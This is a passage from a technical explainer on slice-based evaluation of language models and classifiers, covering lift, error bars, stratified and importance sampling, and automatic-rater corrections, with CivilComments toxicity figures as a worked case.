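# Slice-based evaluation of language models: finding failures that average scores hide

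## What is a slice, and how can a good average hide a bad one?

Slice-based evaluation tests a machine-learning model separately on groups of examples that have something in common, instead of relying on one score for the whole test set. It suits image classifiers and income predictors as well as language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to classify text, answer questions or write. The arithmetic is easiest to see in classifiers, where every answer is either right or wrong.

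An evaluation normally begins with a test set, which is a collection of examples that the developers kept out of the model's training. Each example has a label, the answer that counts as correct, usually because people read the example and agreed on it. In toxic comment detection, for instance, each example is a comment labeled "toxic" or "not toxic". The evaluator runs the model on every example and compares its output with the label. Accuracy is the fraction of outputs that match, and the error rate is the fraction that don't. A single score like this, computed over the whole test set, is an aggregate metric. Benchmarks for language models mostly report aggregate metrics, which can mask specific weaknesses, as *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) points out. Public leaderboards seldom break the scores down, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in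 Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how models handle rare facts.

A slice is a subset of the data that shares a stated property, such as "contains a negation" or "asks to cancel an order". Godfrey, Golab and colleagues (2025), in *Model Slicing for Responsible AI*, describe slicing as dividing a dataset into meaningful subgroups and computing a metric such as accuracy for each. A slicing function is a rule, classifier or prompt that marks each example as in the slice or out of it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Slice-based Learning*, wrote it as a function that returns 1 or 0 for each example, and they did not expect it to be exact. In their illustration, a developer finds that a self-driving car misses cyclists at night. The developer writes one function that separates night from day by pixel brightness and another that calls an existing bicycle detector. Both will misclassify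 some images. The slice share is the fraction of all examples that fall in the slice.

### The weighted average

Suppose that the slices divide the test set so that every example falls in exactly one of them. The number of correct answers overall is then the sum of the correct answers in each slice. Dividing by the total number of examples gives

overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

where each w is a slice share and each a is the accuracy within that slice. The shares add up to 1. The same formula holds for any metric that is an average of per-example scores. It fails for metrics such as F1, which combines two ratios (how many of the flagged items deserved it, and how many deserving items the model flagged).

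The simplest division has two parts, one slice and everything else. Lift is the error rate inside the slice minus the error rate outside it. With w for the slice share, the formula becomes

overall error rate = error rate outside the slice + w × lift

A slice raises the overall error rate by only its share times its lift. If the slice is 1% of the test set, a model can get every example in it wrong and every other example right, and still score 99%. The overall error rate also doesn't account for how serious an error is or who suffers it.

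Large slices move the average, but the average still doesn't show where the errors are. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, 160 questions about documents made of linked tables. It answered 102 correctly, or 64%. The error rate was 65% on questions that took three table lookups to get from a project to its renewal code, and 7.5% on questions that took one, a lift of 57.5 percentage points. These figures imply that each kind of question made up half of the test. The model was very good at short chains of lookups and poor at long ones, but a reader who saw only the 64% would probably think it was mediocre.

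Strengths and weaknesses can also cancel out in an average. Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, sorted 46,000 questions from twelve benchmarks by the skills needed to answer them. Three leading models of that year, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had overall accuracies within 0.4% of one another, but Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. A chemist or a lawyer choosing by overall score would have seen almost no difference between the three. These models are long superseded, but the same thing can happen when comparing other models.

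### A worked case: 48 comments out of 6,000

CivilComments is a public collection of comments on online articles. Paid online workers labelled the comments for toxicity and for which groups of people they mention. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) tested SemSlicer, their tool for building slices with a language model, on a random sample of 6,000 comments. They ran a toxicity classifier on the sample and measured its plain accuracy. They describe the classifier only as a popular model from the public repository Hugging Face and name it in an online appendix.

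The classifier scored 93.5% on the whole sample but 75.0% on the comments that crowdworkers said mention Black people. That slice made up 0.8% of the sample. The slice's rounded accuracy and share fit only one whole number of comments, 48, of which the classifier got 36 right and 12 wrong. Its error rate was 25% on the slice and about 6.4% outside it, a lift of nearly 19 points.

Now suppose that someone fixes the slice, raising its accuracy to the 93.5% average. The classifier would get about nine more comments right out of 6,000, which would raise the overall score by 0.15 of a percentage point, from 93.5% to about 93.65%. A developer watching the overall score could easily mistake that change for noise. Damage to the slice would be almost as hard to see. If the classifier got all 48 of its comments wrong, the overall score would still be 92.9%.

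Yang and colleagues report eight slices of this sample. The last column below multiplies each slice's share by its distance from 93.5%.

| Comments that mention | Slice share | Accuracy | Overall gain if the slice reached 93.5% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2.9% | 87.3% | 0.18 |
| Men | 2.5% | 89.3% | 0.11 |
| Christians | 2.3% | 91.9% | 0.04 |
| White people | 1.4% | 81.4% | 0.17 |
| Muslims | 1.2% | 87.3% | 0.07 |
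| Black people | 0.8% | 75.0% | 0.15 |
| Gay or lesbian people | 0.5% | 82.8% | 0.05 |
| Jews | 0.5% | 92.6% | under 0.01 |

Anyone who wanted to raise the overall score would work on the comments about women, where the classifier is wrong about one time in eight, before the comments about Black people, where it is wrong one time in four. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to which failures to fix first, as well as a poor way to detect them.

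All eight slices fall below the average, some only slightly. An error slice is one where the error rate is clearly higher than on the rest of the data. This is hard to establish for small slices, since a handful of comments either way would shift the 75%. Yang and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed. The probability was less than 1% for comments about Black people, and below their 5% threshold for comments about women, white people, Muslims and gay or lesbian people.

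The overall score also depends on how much of the test set the slice makes up. *WILDS* (2020), a suite of datasets for testing models on data unlike their training data, includes a version of CivilComments in which 3.6% of the test comments mention Black people. With that share, the classifier's overall score would fall to about 93.0% even if its accuracy inside the slice and its accuracy outside it both stayed the same.

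### Even errors, concentrated errors and bad labels

An accuracy of 93.5% on 6,000 comments means about 390 mismatches between classifier and label. Very different situations can produce that number.

The errors may be spread evenly, in which case about three of the 390 would fall among the 48 comments about Black people, instead of twelve, and every slice would have a lift near zero. This can be checked by comparing a slice with the rest of the data, which is more reliable than comparing it with the overall average because a large slice pulls the average towards itself. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, give an example from census data, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Their metric is log loss, a penalty that grows as the model puts less probability on the right answer. The average was 0.35 overall,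 0.41 for men and 0.45 for people in professional occupations. Men differ more from the rest of the data than professionals do. The loss for women was only 0.22, a gap of 0.19, while the gap between professionals and everyone else works out at roughly 0.12. Comparing each slice with the overall average makes professionals look like the weaker one, because men are two thirds of the data and pull the average towards their own loss. Chung and colleagues conclude that if the loss is unacceptable both in a slice and outside it, the model is probably bad overall and the slice is not the problem.

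Some of the apparent errors may instead be mistakes in the labels. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues looked through the 155 mistakes of an image classifier meant to detect cars and found that several were photographs of cars with the wrong label. Labeling errors lower every score a little if they are spread evenly, but if they are concentrated in one slice, they look exactly like a weakness of the model. CivilComments may have this problem. Its toxicity labels are majority votes of at least ten crowdworkers, and *WILDS* raises the possibility that annotators disagree more often about comments that mention certain groups.

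Label noise alone could explain the 75% accuracy measured in the worked case if about 21% of the labels in the slice, or ten out of 48, were wrong. This assumes that the classifier is as accurate on comments about Black people as on all the others, and that label errors are unrelated to its own mistakes. With two possible labels, a wrong label makes a correct answer look like an error, and occasionally makes an error look correct. An error rate of 21% seems high for labels decided by a ten-person vote, though not absurd for a judgement as subjective as toxicity. Anyone with the data could settle most of the question by reading the twelve comments where the classifier and the label disagree.

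The remaining possibility is that the model makes more mistakes on one kind of input, and there is good reason to suspect that here. Earlier studies that *WILDS* cites found that toxicity classifiers learn to treat the mention of certain groups as a sign of toxicity. Its test data fit this explanation, since 32% of the comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with 9% of those that mention Christians. In one of its experiments, the classifiers correctly labelled 72.2% of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people and 92.6% of those that mention Christians. Ranking all eight identity groups by their toxic share gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how often the classifiers wrongly flagged non-toxic comments, with one neighbouring pair swapped. A cue that works reasonably well across the whole dataset fails on the non-toxic comments that contain it. Eyuboglu and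 colleagues produced the same effect on purpose by training a necktie detector on photographs in which people with ties mostly wore glasses. The detector was correct for 99.1% of people without ties overall, but for only about half of those who wore glasses.

Accuracy on a slice still mixes two kinds of mistake, flagging harmless comments and missing toxic ones. *WILDS* therefore splits each identity group by label, which gives sixteen groups. Its standard classifier averaged 92.2% accuracy over the test set but 56.0% on the worst group. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), which uses the same dataset, the lowest accuracy was 44.0%, on non-toxic comments that mention Black people, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

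Concentrated errors matter because they fall repeatedly on the same people. If errors were spread evenly, every writer would face the same risk of a wrong verdict, about one in fifteen per comment. In the worked case, someone who posts ten comments about Black people should expect two or three wrong verdicts, while someone who posts ten comments about other things should expect fewer than one. The people affected write about the group but may not belong to it, since CivilComments records what a comment mentions and nothing about its author. In other settings, the errors may affect people who sent the model nothing, like the cyclists in the example from Chen and colleagues, and there a slice's small share of the data indicates very little about the harm.

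### When slices overlap

The weighted average requires every example to belong to exactly one slice, but the slices people care about rarely divide the data that way. A comment can mention both women and Muslims, and many comments mention no group at all. Multiplying each of the eight slices' shares by its accuracy and adding the results would count some comments twice and leave out most of the sample. Because the slices overlap, the gains in the table's last column also do not add up to the gain from fixing all eight slices together.

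One remedy is to divide the data more finely. Two overlapping slices make four groups that do not overlap: examples with only the first property, only the second, both, or neither. The formula applies to those four groups. But each further property doubles the number of groups, so the eight identities in *WILDS* yield 256, many of them nearly empty. According to *WILDS*, accuracy on such intersections is hard to estimate, even with 133,782 test comments, because some identities are rare and so are toxic comments.

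The two-part version avoids this problem because a slice and the rest of the data never overlap. Evaluators can compute lift for as many slices as they like, one at a time, but they can't treat the results as separate discoveries. In the table-lookup experiment, Repantis and colleagues confirmed five slices with higher error rates, including long lookup chains, long chains combined with an indirectly worded question, and long chains combined with flattened table formatting. All five involved long chains, and the researchers interpreted them as signs of one common pattern.

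## How many labels does it take to find and measure a rare failure?

Lift is easy to calculate once enough members of a slice have labels. For a rare slice, labeling takes the most work because somebody has to read each example and decide what the right answer was.

Take a slice that makes up 0.5% of the data, on which the model is wrong 40% of the time. Suppose a team labels 1,000 random examples. About 5 of them belong to the slice, and the model is wrong on about 2 of those. How many errors actually turn up is a matter of luck. Each label has a 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002 chance of revealing an error from the slice, and the binomial formula gives the chance that n labels reveal exactly k of them:

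P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × 0.002ᵏ × 0.998ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With 1,000 labels, the chance of seeing no such error is 14%, and the chance of seeing three or more is 32%. If the model is also wrong on 6% of everything else, even three such errors would be easy to overlook among about 60 unrelated mistakes.

With 200 labelled examples from the slice, the team could measure its error rate to within about 7 percentage points. Finding that many by random sampling takes about 40,000 labels. At a minute each, that is 667 hours, nearly all of it spent on examples outside the slice.

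The team needs fewer labels if a slicing function can identify members of the slice from the input alone. They run the function over 40,000 unlabelled examples, and people label only the 200 or so that it marks. The resulting estimate covers only the marked examples, which may differ from the slice the team intended to measure. For example, if a keyword rule for negation catches "not" and "never" but misses "hardly", the estimate leaves out the model's errors on "hardly".

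### Error bars on small samples

The standard error is the typical distance between the error rate in a random sample and the true rate. For an error rate p and n labels it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. If the team repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. With an error rate of 40%, the standard error is 22 points for 5 labelled members of the slice and 3.5 points for 200. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way takes 369 labelled members, or about 74,000 labels on randomly chosen examples.

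The formula is unreliable when errors are few. For a sample with no errors, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the team had proved the model perfect. The rule of three works better: after n labels without an error, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because a model with error rate p gets n examples in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n. So 300 labels without an error rule out an error rate above 1% at that confidence level. The same rule gives the number of labels needed to see a failure once. Errors from the 0.5% slice make up 0.2% of all examples, so the team needs about 3/0.002 = 1,500 random labels for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

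The rule is too rough for very small samples, but the exact calculation is easy. Five clean labels rule out only error rates above 45%. A slice with a 40% error rate produces five correct answers in a row about 8% of the time.

The Wilson interval handles both small samples and rates near zero. It consists of every true rate p for which the observed rate p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error comes from p and not from p̂. Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives

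[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With 36 correct answers out of 48, the interval for the comments about Black people in CivilComments runs from roughly 61% to 85%. All of it lies below the classifier's 93.5% average, but the classifier could be wrong on anywhere from about one comment in seven to two in five. The interval accounts only for chance in the sampling, not for bad labels or for somebody having looked through many slices and reported the worst.

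In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) applied the same arithmetic to human annotators' mistakes. They considered batches of 1,000 annotations in which an expert checks a random subset. If 5% of the annotations are wrong, checking 100 gives an estimate of 5% plus or minus 4 points, and checking 200 narrows the margin to 2.75 points. They judged the margins too wide to be useful for samples smaller than about 300. They also warn strongly against the textbook interval built from the plain standard error, because for rates near 0 or 1 it contains the true value less often than it should. They use an exact interval instead, which tends to require slightly more checks than necessary.

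A team that only needs to know whether an error rate is acceptable can use acceptance sampling, which decides this without estimating the rate. The team chooses an error rate it would accept, a higher one it would reject, and how much risk it will take of a wrong decision in each direction. In the sequential version, an inspector checks items one at a time and stops once there is enough evidence to decide. Klie and colleagues found that this can cut the number of checks by up to half while giving similar guarantees. The saving was larger on CoNLL-2003, a dataset of names marked in news text, where 6.4% of the sentences contain an annotation error. With 2% as the acceptable rate and 5% as the unacceptable one, the sequential plan took 98 checks on average, compared with 288 or 443 for a confidence interval, depending on the error rate assumed in advance.

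Acceptance sampling does worse when the true rate lies between the two thresholds. On IMDB, a set of film reviews with 2.0% wrong labels, it needed an average of 462 checks with thresholds of 1% and 3%, and gave an inconclusive mix of verdicts. For slices, it suits a question such as "is this model's error rate on cancellation requests low enough to release it?", provided the team won't also need an estimate of the rate.

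### Spending labels where the errors vary

A team that can sort its data before labelling can do better than a random draw. Imagine a rule that marks 5% of the examples as suspicious. The model is wrong on 20% of these and on 0.5% of the rest, so its overall error rate is 1.475%. The two groups are strata: they don't overlap, and together they cover everything. The team draws a separate random sample from each stratum and takes the usual weighted average of the two error rates. With W for a stratum's share of the data, n for its number of labels and S = √(p(1 − p)) for the standard deviation of its errors, that average has

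standard error = √(W₁²S₁²/n₁ + W₂²S₂²/n₂)

The team can choose n₁ and n₂. The classical method is Neyman allocation, which gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation (W × S). *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains that this minimises the variance of the overall estimate for a fixed budget. W × S is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020 for the suspicious stratum and 0.95 × 0.0705 = 0.067 for the rest, so the suspicious stratum gets 23% of the labels although it holds 5% of the data.

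| How the team spends 1,000 labels | Suspicious stratum | Rest | Standard error of the overall error rate (points) | Standard error of the lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 50 | about 950 | 0.38 | about 5.7 |
| In proportion to stratum size | 50 | 950 | 0.36 | 5.7 |
| Neyman allocation for the overall rate | 230 | 770 | 0.28 | 2.6 |
| Neyman allocation for the lift | 850 | 150 | 0.55 | 1.5 |

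Random sampling would need about 1,920 labels to get down to 0.28 points, so Neyman allocation nearly halves the number of labels needed. Fixing the strata's shares without moving labels between them helps very little.

The last row applies the same principle to estimating lift. Lift is a difference between two groups and doesn't depend on their sizes, so each group gets labels in proportion to its standard deviation alone. The estimate of lift is then nearly four times as precise as in a random sample, but the estimate of the overall error rate is less precise. A team therefore has to decide which estimate matters more before it allocates its labels.

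All of this assumes that the team knows the standard deviations, which depend on the error rates it is trying to measure. *TS-Neyman* estimates them as the labels come in, using Thompson sampling. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each stratum, draws one at random, allocates labels as if it were true, and updates the range. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) describes a test that used a small language model, Qwen-3.5 2B, as a stand-in for a larger one, Qwen-3.5 9B, on exam questions sorted into five strata. Equal and proportional allocation both had about 91% of the squared error of random sampling. The approximate Neyman rule had about 84%, which is close to what perfect knowledge of the strata would have allowed and saves about one label in six compared with random sampling.

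A bad guess about the standard deviations can also make the estimate less accurate. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using 19 question-answering systems that had each answered the same 1,000 questions. People had judged whether the evidence cited for each answer supported it, and an automatic scorer had rated every answer. The researchers sorted each system's answers into ten bins by automatic score, used the scores to predict where human judgements would vary, and allocated 250 labels accordingly. Compared with proportional allocation over the same bins, this reduced squared error for 13 of the 19 systems. The changes in squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

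The worst case came from overconfident scores. In one system's top bin, the automatic scores were almost all close to 1, so the rule predicted hardly any variation and cut the bin's quota from 25 labels to 5. Human judges had accepted only 77% of those answers. This is a concern when looking for hidden failures, because the high scores led the rule to take labels away from a bin that contained many errors. When Liu and colleagues made the predicted probabilities more extreme, squared error rose in 26 of 27 configurations.

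They recommend starting with proportional sampling within bins of the automatic score, then taking a weighted average of the human labels. This works better than the proportional row in the table above suggests, because a good automatic score separates right answers from wrong ones far more sharply than a rule that flags one example in twenty. Leaving out the score bins raised squared error by 7% to 62% on human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, and more than doubled it for at least ten of the 19 question-answering systems. But the bins shouldn't be too fine. With 100 labels on one dataset, five bins in each of four task groups worked better than ten, which left 30 of the 40 strata with two labels each.

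### Importance sampling, and why a skewed sample needs weights

Strata treat every example within a group alike. Importance sampling gives each example its own chance of selection, so that the team can draw the likeliest failures most often. If p(x) is the chance of drawing example x in a plain random sample and q(x) the chance the team actually used, each error counts p(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

estimated error rate = (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the errors found

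Suppose the team draws each suspicious example ten times as often as each of the others. About 345 of the 1,000 labels then go to the suspicious 5% and reveal about 69 errors, while the other 655 reveal about 3. The model is wrong on 7.2% of the labelled examples, nearly five times its true error rate of 1.475%.

Weighting the errors corrects for the team's oversampling of suspicious examples. An error among those examples counts as 0.145, and an error among the rest counts as 1.45. On average, the weighted errors add up to 14.75 per 1,000 labels, which is the true rate of 1.475%. The standard error is 0.28 percentage points, about as good as with Neyman allocation. Stratified samples need the same correction. In the table's Neyman sample, the model is wrong on about 5% of the labelled examples, so the strata must be weighted to recover the true rate.

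Ideally, a team would sample only failures, but that would require already having the labels. Teams instead use a stand-in, such as the model's own uncertainty, and a poor one can make the estimate unreliable. If the model is confidently wrong on some kind of input, those examples are unlikely to be selected but get a large weight when they are. Most samples will miss them and give an estimate that is too low, and an occasional sample will include one or two and give an estimate that is far too high.

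*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (Gray, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) describes how economists at the Reserve Bank of Australia checked a language model that picks out paragraphs about wages from notes of business interviews. Only 7% of paragraphs score above the 0.9 cut-off, so 600 random paragraphs would include about 42 of them. The economists instead divided the scores into ten bands and took 60 paragraphs from each. The lowest band holds about 70% of all paragraphs and the highest about 7%, so a paragraph from the lowest band has to count ten times as much as one from the highest. In 1,000 simulated repetitions, sampling by band reduced the variance of the estimated recall (the share of wage paragraphs that the model finds) from 0.034 under random sampling to 0.014. The variance for precision (the share of flagged paragraphs that are really about wages) fell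 less, from 0.045 to 0.036. The paper's written formula takes a weighted average of the bands' F1 scores, which doesn't give the overall F1. It is safer to weight the counts of hits, misses and false alarms and compute F1 from the totals.

Weights can correct a sample only if every part of the data had some chance of selection. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics*, examined a set of 2,000 sentences for testing tools that detect expressions of grievance. Half of the sentences had scored high on a word list of grievance terms, and the other half were described as "random". But every "random" sentence scored below 0.05 on the word list, while every sentence in the first half scored above 0.30. Sentences scoring between those values were not eligible, so no set of weights can make the set represent the whole corpus. An overall score on it applies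 only to this equal mix of low-scoring and high-scoring sentences.

The mixture changed the results a good deal. Annotators found at least a trace of grievance or a related theme in 46% of the high-scoring sentences and 23% of the low-scoring ones, or 34% of the pool. When Tian and Rizoiu drew 1,500 sentences at random, the figure was 12.9%. Selection can't fully explain the difference, because 12.9% is lower than the rate in either half of the pool. The new annotators read each sentence in its full post, while the earlier ones had seen it alone, which probably accounts for some of the gap. A keyword-based slicing function can also miss relevant sentences, since annotators found these themes in 228 of the 1,000 sentences that scored low on the word list.

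### Combining strata with importance sampling

Stratified sampling ensures that every part of the data gets its share of labels, and importance sampling concentrates labels on likely errors. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combined the two to monitor a classifier after release, when errors are rare and the labels arrive in a single batch. Their procedure has five steps.

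1. Divide the data into strata, for example by the class that the model predicted.
2. Give each stratum labels in proportion to its size.
3. Within each stratum, draw examples with a probability that rises with a score such as the model's uncertainty.
4. Label them, and weight each error by p/q within its stratum.
5. Add up the strata's error rates, each multiplied by the stratum's share W.

In symbols, with j for the stratum,

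estimated error rate = Σⱼ Wⱼ × (1/nⱼ) × the sum of pⱼ(x)/qⱼ(x) over the errors found in stratum j

They use proportional allocation in step 2 rather than Neyman allocation, which they consider infeasible for monitoring because estimating how much each stratum varies would itself take many labels.

They report results as relative efficiency, the squared error of random sampling divided by that of the method, so a value of 2 means the method is about as accurate as random sampling with twice as many labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, combining importance sampling with strata reached 8.97 with 100 labels. Importance sampling alone reached 7.84, and strata alone did not help, at 0.95. With 50 labels on a small breast cancer dataset, the combination reached 1.65 and strata alone 1.24, while importance sampling alone was slightly worse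 than random sampling, at 0.92.

The combination sometimes does worse than importance sampling alone. On Digits, another set of handwritten numerals, it reached only 2.20 with 80 labels, compared with 3.44 for importance sampling alone. It was also slightly behind on the image set CIFAR10 with 750 labels (1.59 against 1.62) and on a proprietary dataset with 2,500 (4.53 against 4.86), though both of those gaps are well within the margin of error.

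The two-stratum example above suggests one way this can happen. If the scores separate suspicious examples from the rest but don't distinguish between examples within either group, the combination reduces to proportional allocation, with a standard error of 0.36 points. Plain importance sampling can move labels from one group to the other, which lowers the standard error to 0.28 points. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's theorem describes the same trade-off in general. The combination is more precise when removing the chance variation between strata reduces the error more than shifting labels across them would.

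Four of their six datasets are tables and two are images; none contains text. The sampling theory doesn't depend on the kind of data, but the size of the gain depends on how well the score predicts errors, which has to be measured again for a language model. The published comparison also shows representative settings from a larger grid of strata and score exponents, whereas a team using the method must choose one setting before it sees any labels. Methods that adjust the sampling as labels come in did even better on MNIST, reaching 10.31 with 100 labels, but worse on the breast cancer data, at 1.22 with 50.

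### Borrowing strength from similar groups

Sometimes no more labels are available. In a health study of a few thousand people that mirrors the US population, about 1.3% would be African American men aged 39 to 52, a few dozen at most. In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) proposed using data from people who resemble them, such as somewhat younger African American men or white men of the same age.

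The analyst fits a second statistical model, the evaluation model, to the original model's scores for everyone in the data at once. This model describes how the scores are distributed for each true outcome, given a person's demographic group and other measurements. The analyst then simulates many scores for a small group and computes the metric from them. To check the evaluation model, the analyst compares its predictions on fresh data with those of a simple smoothed histogram of the group's own scores. If the histogram predicts better, the analyst uses the group's own data instead. The analyst also repeats the estimate on resampled data to obtain a confidence interval.

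Miller and colleagues tested this on simulated heart-risk scores for five million people and on 96,229 hospital admissions of patients with diabetes. They drew small samples, estimated each group's metrics, and compared the results with those from the full data. The estimates generally improved, most of all for the smallest groups, but the intervals were slightly too narrow. When the original model's behaviour depended on combinations of traits, such as race together with age, an evaluation model that only added up separate effects had a much larger error than the plain estimate. The check against the histogram did reveal this problem.

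Borrowing from similar slices can hide a high error rate in a slice with few labels. Suppose that similar slices have an error rate of 5%, and that the analyst gives this fact the weight of 20 labels. A slice with 2 errors among 5 labelled examples then gets an estimate of (2 + 20 × 0.05) / (5 + 20) = 12%. If the slice's true error rate is 40%, this estimate is far too low. With 80 errors among 200 examples, the estimate would be 37%, which is close to the true rate. Borrowing relies on a slice behaving like similar slices, but people look for error slices because some don't. It therefore suits a long list of ordinary subgroups better than a single slice that someone has reason to suspect.

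### Automatic scores and a few human labels

With language models there is another source of cheap information. A second language model can grade every answer, but such automatic raters can be biased, and as Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, point out, the bias can grow if developers tune a model to please the rater. Prediction-powered inference uses the rater on everything and a few human labels to measure how far off it is:

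estimate = average rating over all answers + average of (human label − rating) over the answers with both

Suppose the rater accepts 90% of 10,000 answers. People have also judged 300 of these answers, and they accept 84% where the rater accepts 91%. The rater's acceptance rate is 7 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 83%. If the rater and the humans disagree on 27 of the 300 answers, the standard error is about 1.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the human labels alone. Reaching 1.7 points with only human labels would take roughly 160 more of them. Ratings that agreed with people less often would reduce the standard error less, so later versions of the method multiply the ratings by a weight that falls towards zero when they are uninformative.

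Fisch and colleagues apply the correction separately within each stratum, with its own weight and number of human labels. A rater may judge answers about the capital of France well and answers about the best way to cook a hamburger poorly, and a single correction would average the two. Rare slices especially need separate treatment, because 300 random human labels will include only one or two from a slice with a 0.5% share. If the rater has the same blind spot as the model it grades, the correction will show almost no sign of it.

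For estimates slice by slice, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, propose a method called LACE. It starts from the accuracy on the labelled members of a slice and adjusts for the luck of the draw:

slice accuracy = accuracy on labelled members − β × (average signal on labelled members − average signal on all members)

The signal can be a grader's score, the model's stated confidence or several such measures together. If the labelled algebra problems happen to have higher scores than algebra problems in general, the sample was probably an easy one, and the estimate comes down. The method learns β separately for each slice from the same labels. A biased signal does no harm as such, because its average cancels out in the subtraction. The gain over labels alone is

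1 / (1 − (1 − π)R²)

where π is the fraction of examples with correct labels and R² is the share of the variation in correctness, within the slice, that the signals explain. If a tenth of the examples have labels and the signals explain half of the variation, the gain is 1.8.

Zhang and colleagues report gains of 2.73 to 11.03 times on eight benchmarks, including school mathematics and science questions. By their formula, a gain of 11.03 times would require signals that explain at least 91% of the variation in correctness, which is close to already knowing which answers are correct. Such signals are possible when the grader can solve the problems itself, but much less likely when correctness is a matter of human judgement.

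Liu and colleagues got far smaller gains on human judgements, partly because they compared against a stronger baseline. Without score bins, a linear correction lowered squared error by about 5% to 38% on the preference data. When they first used the same scores to divide the sample into ten bins, even the best fixed linear correction, chosen using all the human labels, lowered the error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27% across the preference and question-answering data. Stratifying and correcting use mostly the same information from a score, so a team that has done one can expect little further gain from the other.

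Lower error in the estimate doesn't guarantee reliable error bars either. One of their adaptive procedures used a first round of labels to plan a second, then pooled the two. Its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

### When the rare thing is an output

The failures discussed so far come from rare inputs, but a language model can also answer the same prompt well nearly every time and terribly once in 100,000 tries. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a failure that occurred once in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a given prompt leads to a bad output that an automatic classifier can recognise. Because the classifier labels the outputs, the bottleneck is generating enough text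 rather than collecting human labels.

The algorithm starts thousands of answers to the same prompt and gives them equal weights that add up to 1. It extends each answer by a few tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. Then it groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to turn bad. Each group gets about the same number of places in the next round, so the algorithm copies answers in small groups that seem likely to turn bad and drops some from large groups that seem harmless. The answers now in each group share its total weight equally. After several rounds, the algorithm adds up the weights of the finished answers that the classifier marks as bad. This estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but a poor grouping makes it noisy.

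In one test, a small story-writing model continued a story about a girl who finds an old cabinet. The researchers estimated the chance of a toxic continuation at 1.24 in 100,000 from about a million ordinary samples. In the best settings, the method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling when it used groups built from the model's internal activations early on and from the classifier's score later. It was 0.18 times as efficient with random groups and 0.38 times with the classifier's score alone. The classifier has little information when a story is only a few words long.

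These results are less precise than they look. In the best setting, the average over 40 runs was 1.29 in 100,000, but single runs typically differed from that average by 2.0 in 100,000, which is more than the quantity being measured. The reference figure amounts to 13 toxic stories among 1,048,576 and is itself uncertain by about 28%, so reported relative errors of 4% and 1% can't show which setting is more accurate. For requests for help with illegal goods put to Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model from 2024, the method estimated a harmful-answer rate of 0.31%, while two rival methods estimated 0.57% and zero. The reference rate was 0.25%, based on about 25 harmful answers.

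### Measuring a known failure and finding an unknown one

Nearly all of these designs measure a failure that somebody has already described. Stratified sampling needs a rule for sorting the data, the evaluation model needs a list of groups, and weighted ensembles need a classifier for the bad output. The automatic rater can be corrected within a slice only after somebody has named the slice. Acceptance sampling is a way to accept or reject a batch that somebody has already chosen.

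Importance sampling helps the search somewhat because it gives people more errors to read. In the example above, it yields about 72 errors per 1,000 labels, compared with about 15 from a random sample. But most of them are errors of the kind the score already pointed to. A random sample doesn't depend on what anyone suspects, so it can reveal any kind of failure, but only at the slow rate calculated at the start. Active slice discovery tries to speed this up by choosing which examples to label in order to find slices that nobody has named.

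Using more labels to measure a known failure leaves fewer for finding unknown ones. Suppose the slice with the 0.5% share and the 40% error rate lies unnoticed among the examples that the team considers safe. A random sample of 1,000 labeled examples would contain 2 of its errors on average. Neyman allocation for the overall error rate would reduce that to 1.6, and the allocation that best measures the suspicious stratum's lift would reduce it to 0.3. With that last design, the team would learn a great deal about the weakness it already knew of but would have roughly a three in four chance of finding none of the unnoticed slice's errors.

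## How do people define slices in text?

Evaluators can slice a census table by columns such as age, sex and occupation, but most text has no such columns. They have to choose a property that might matter and then find a way to tell which examples have it. The usual choices are what the user wants and the text's topic, language, length and wording.

### Intent, and requests that match none

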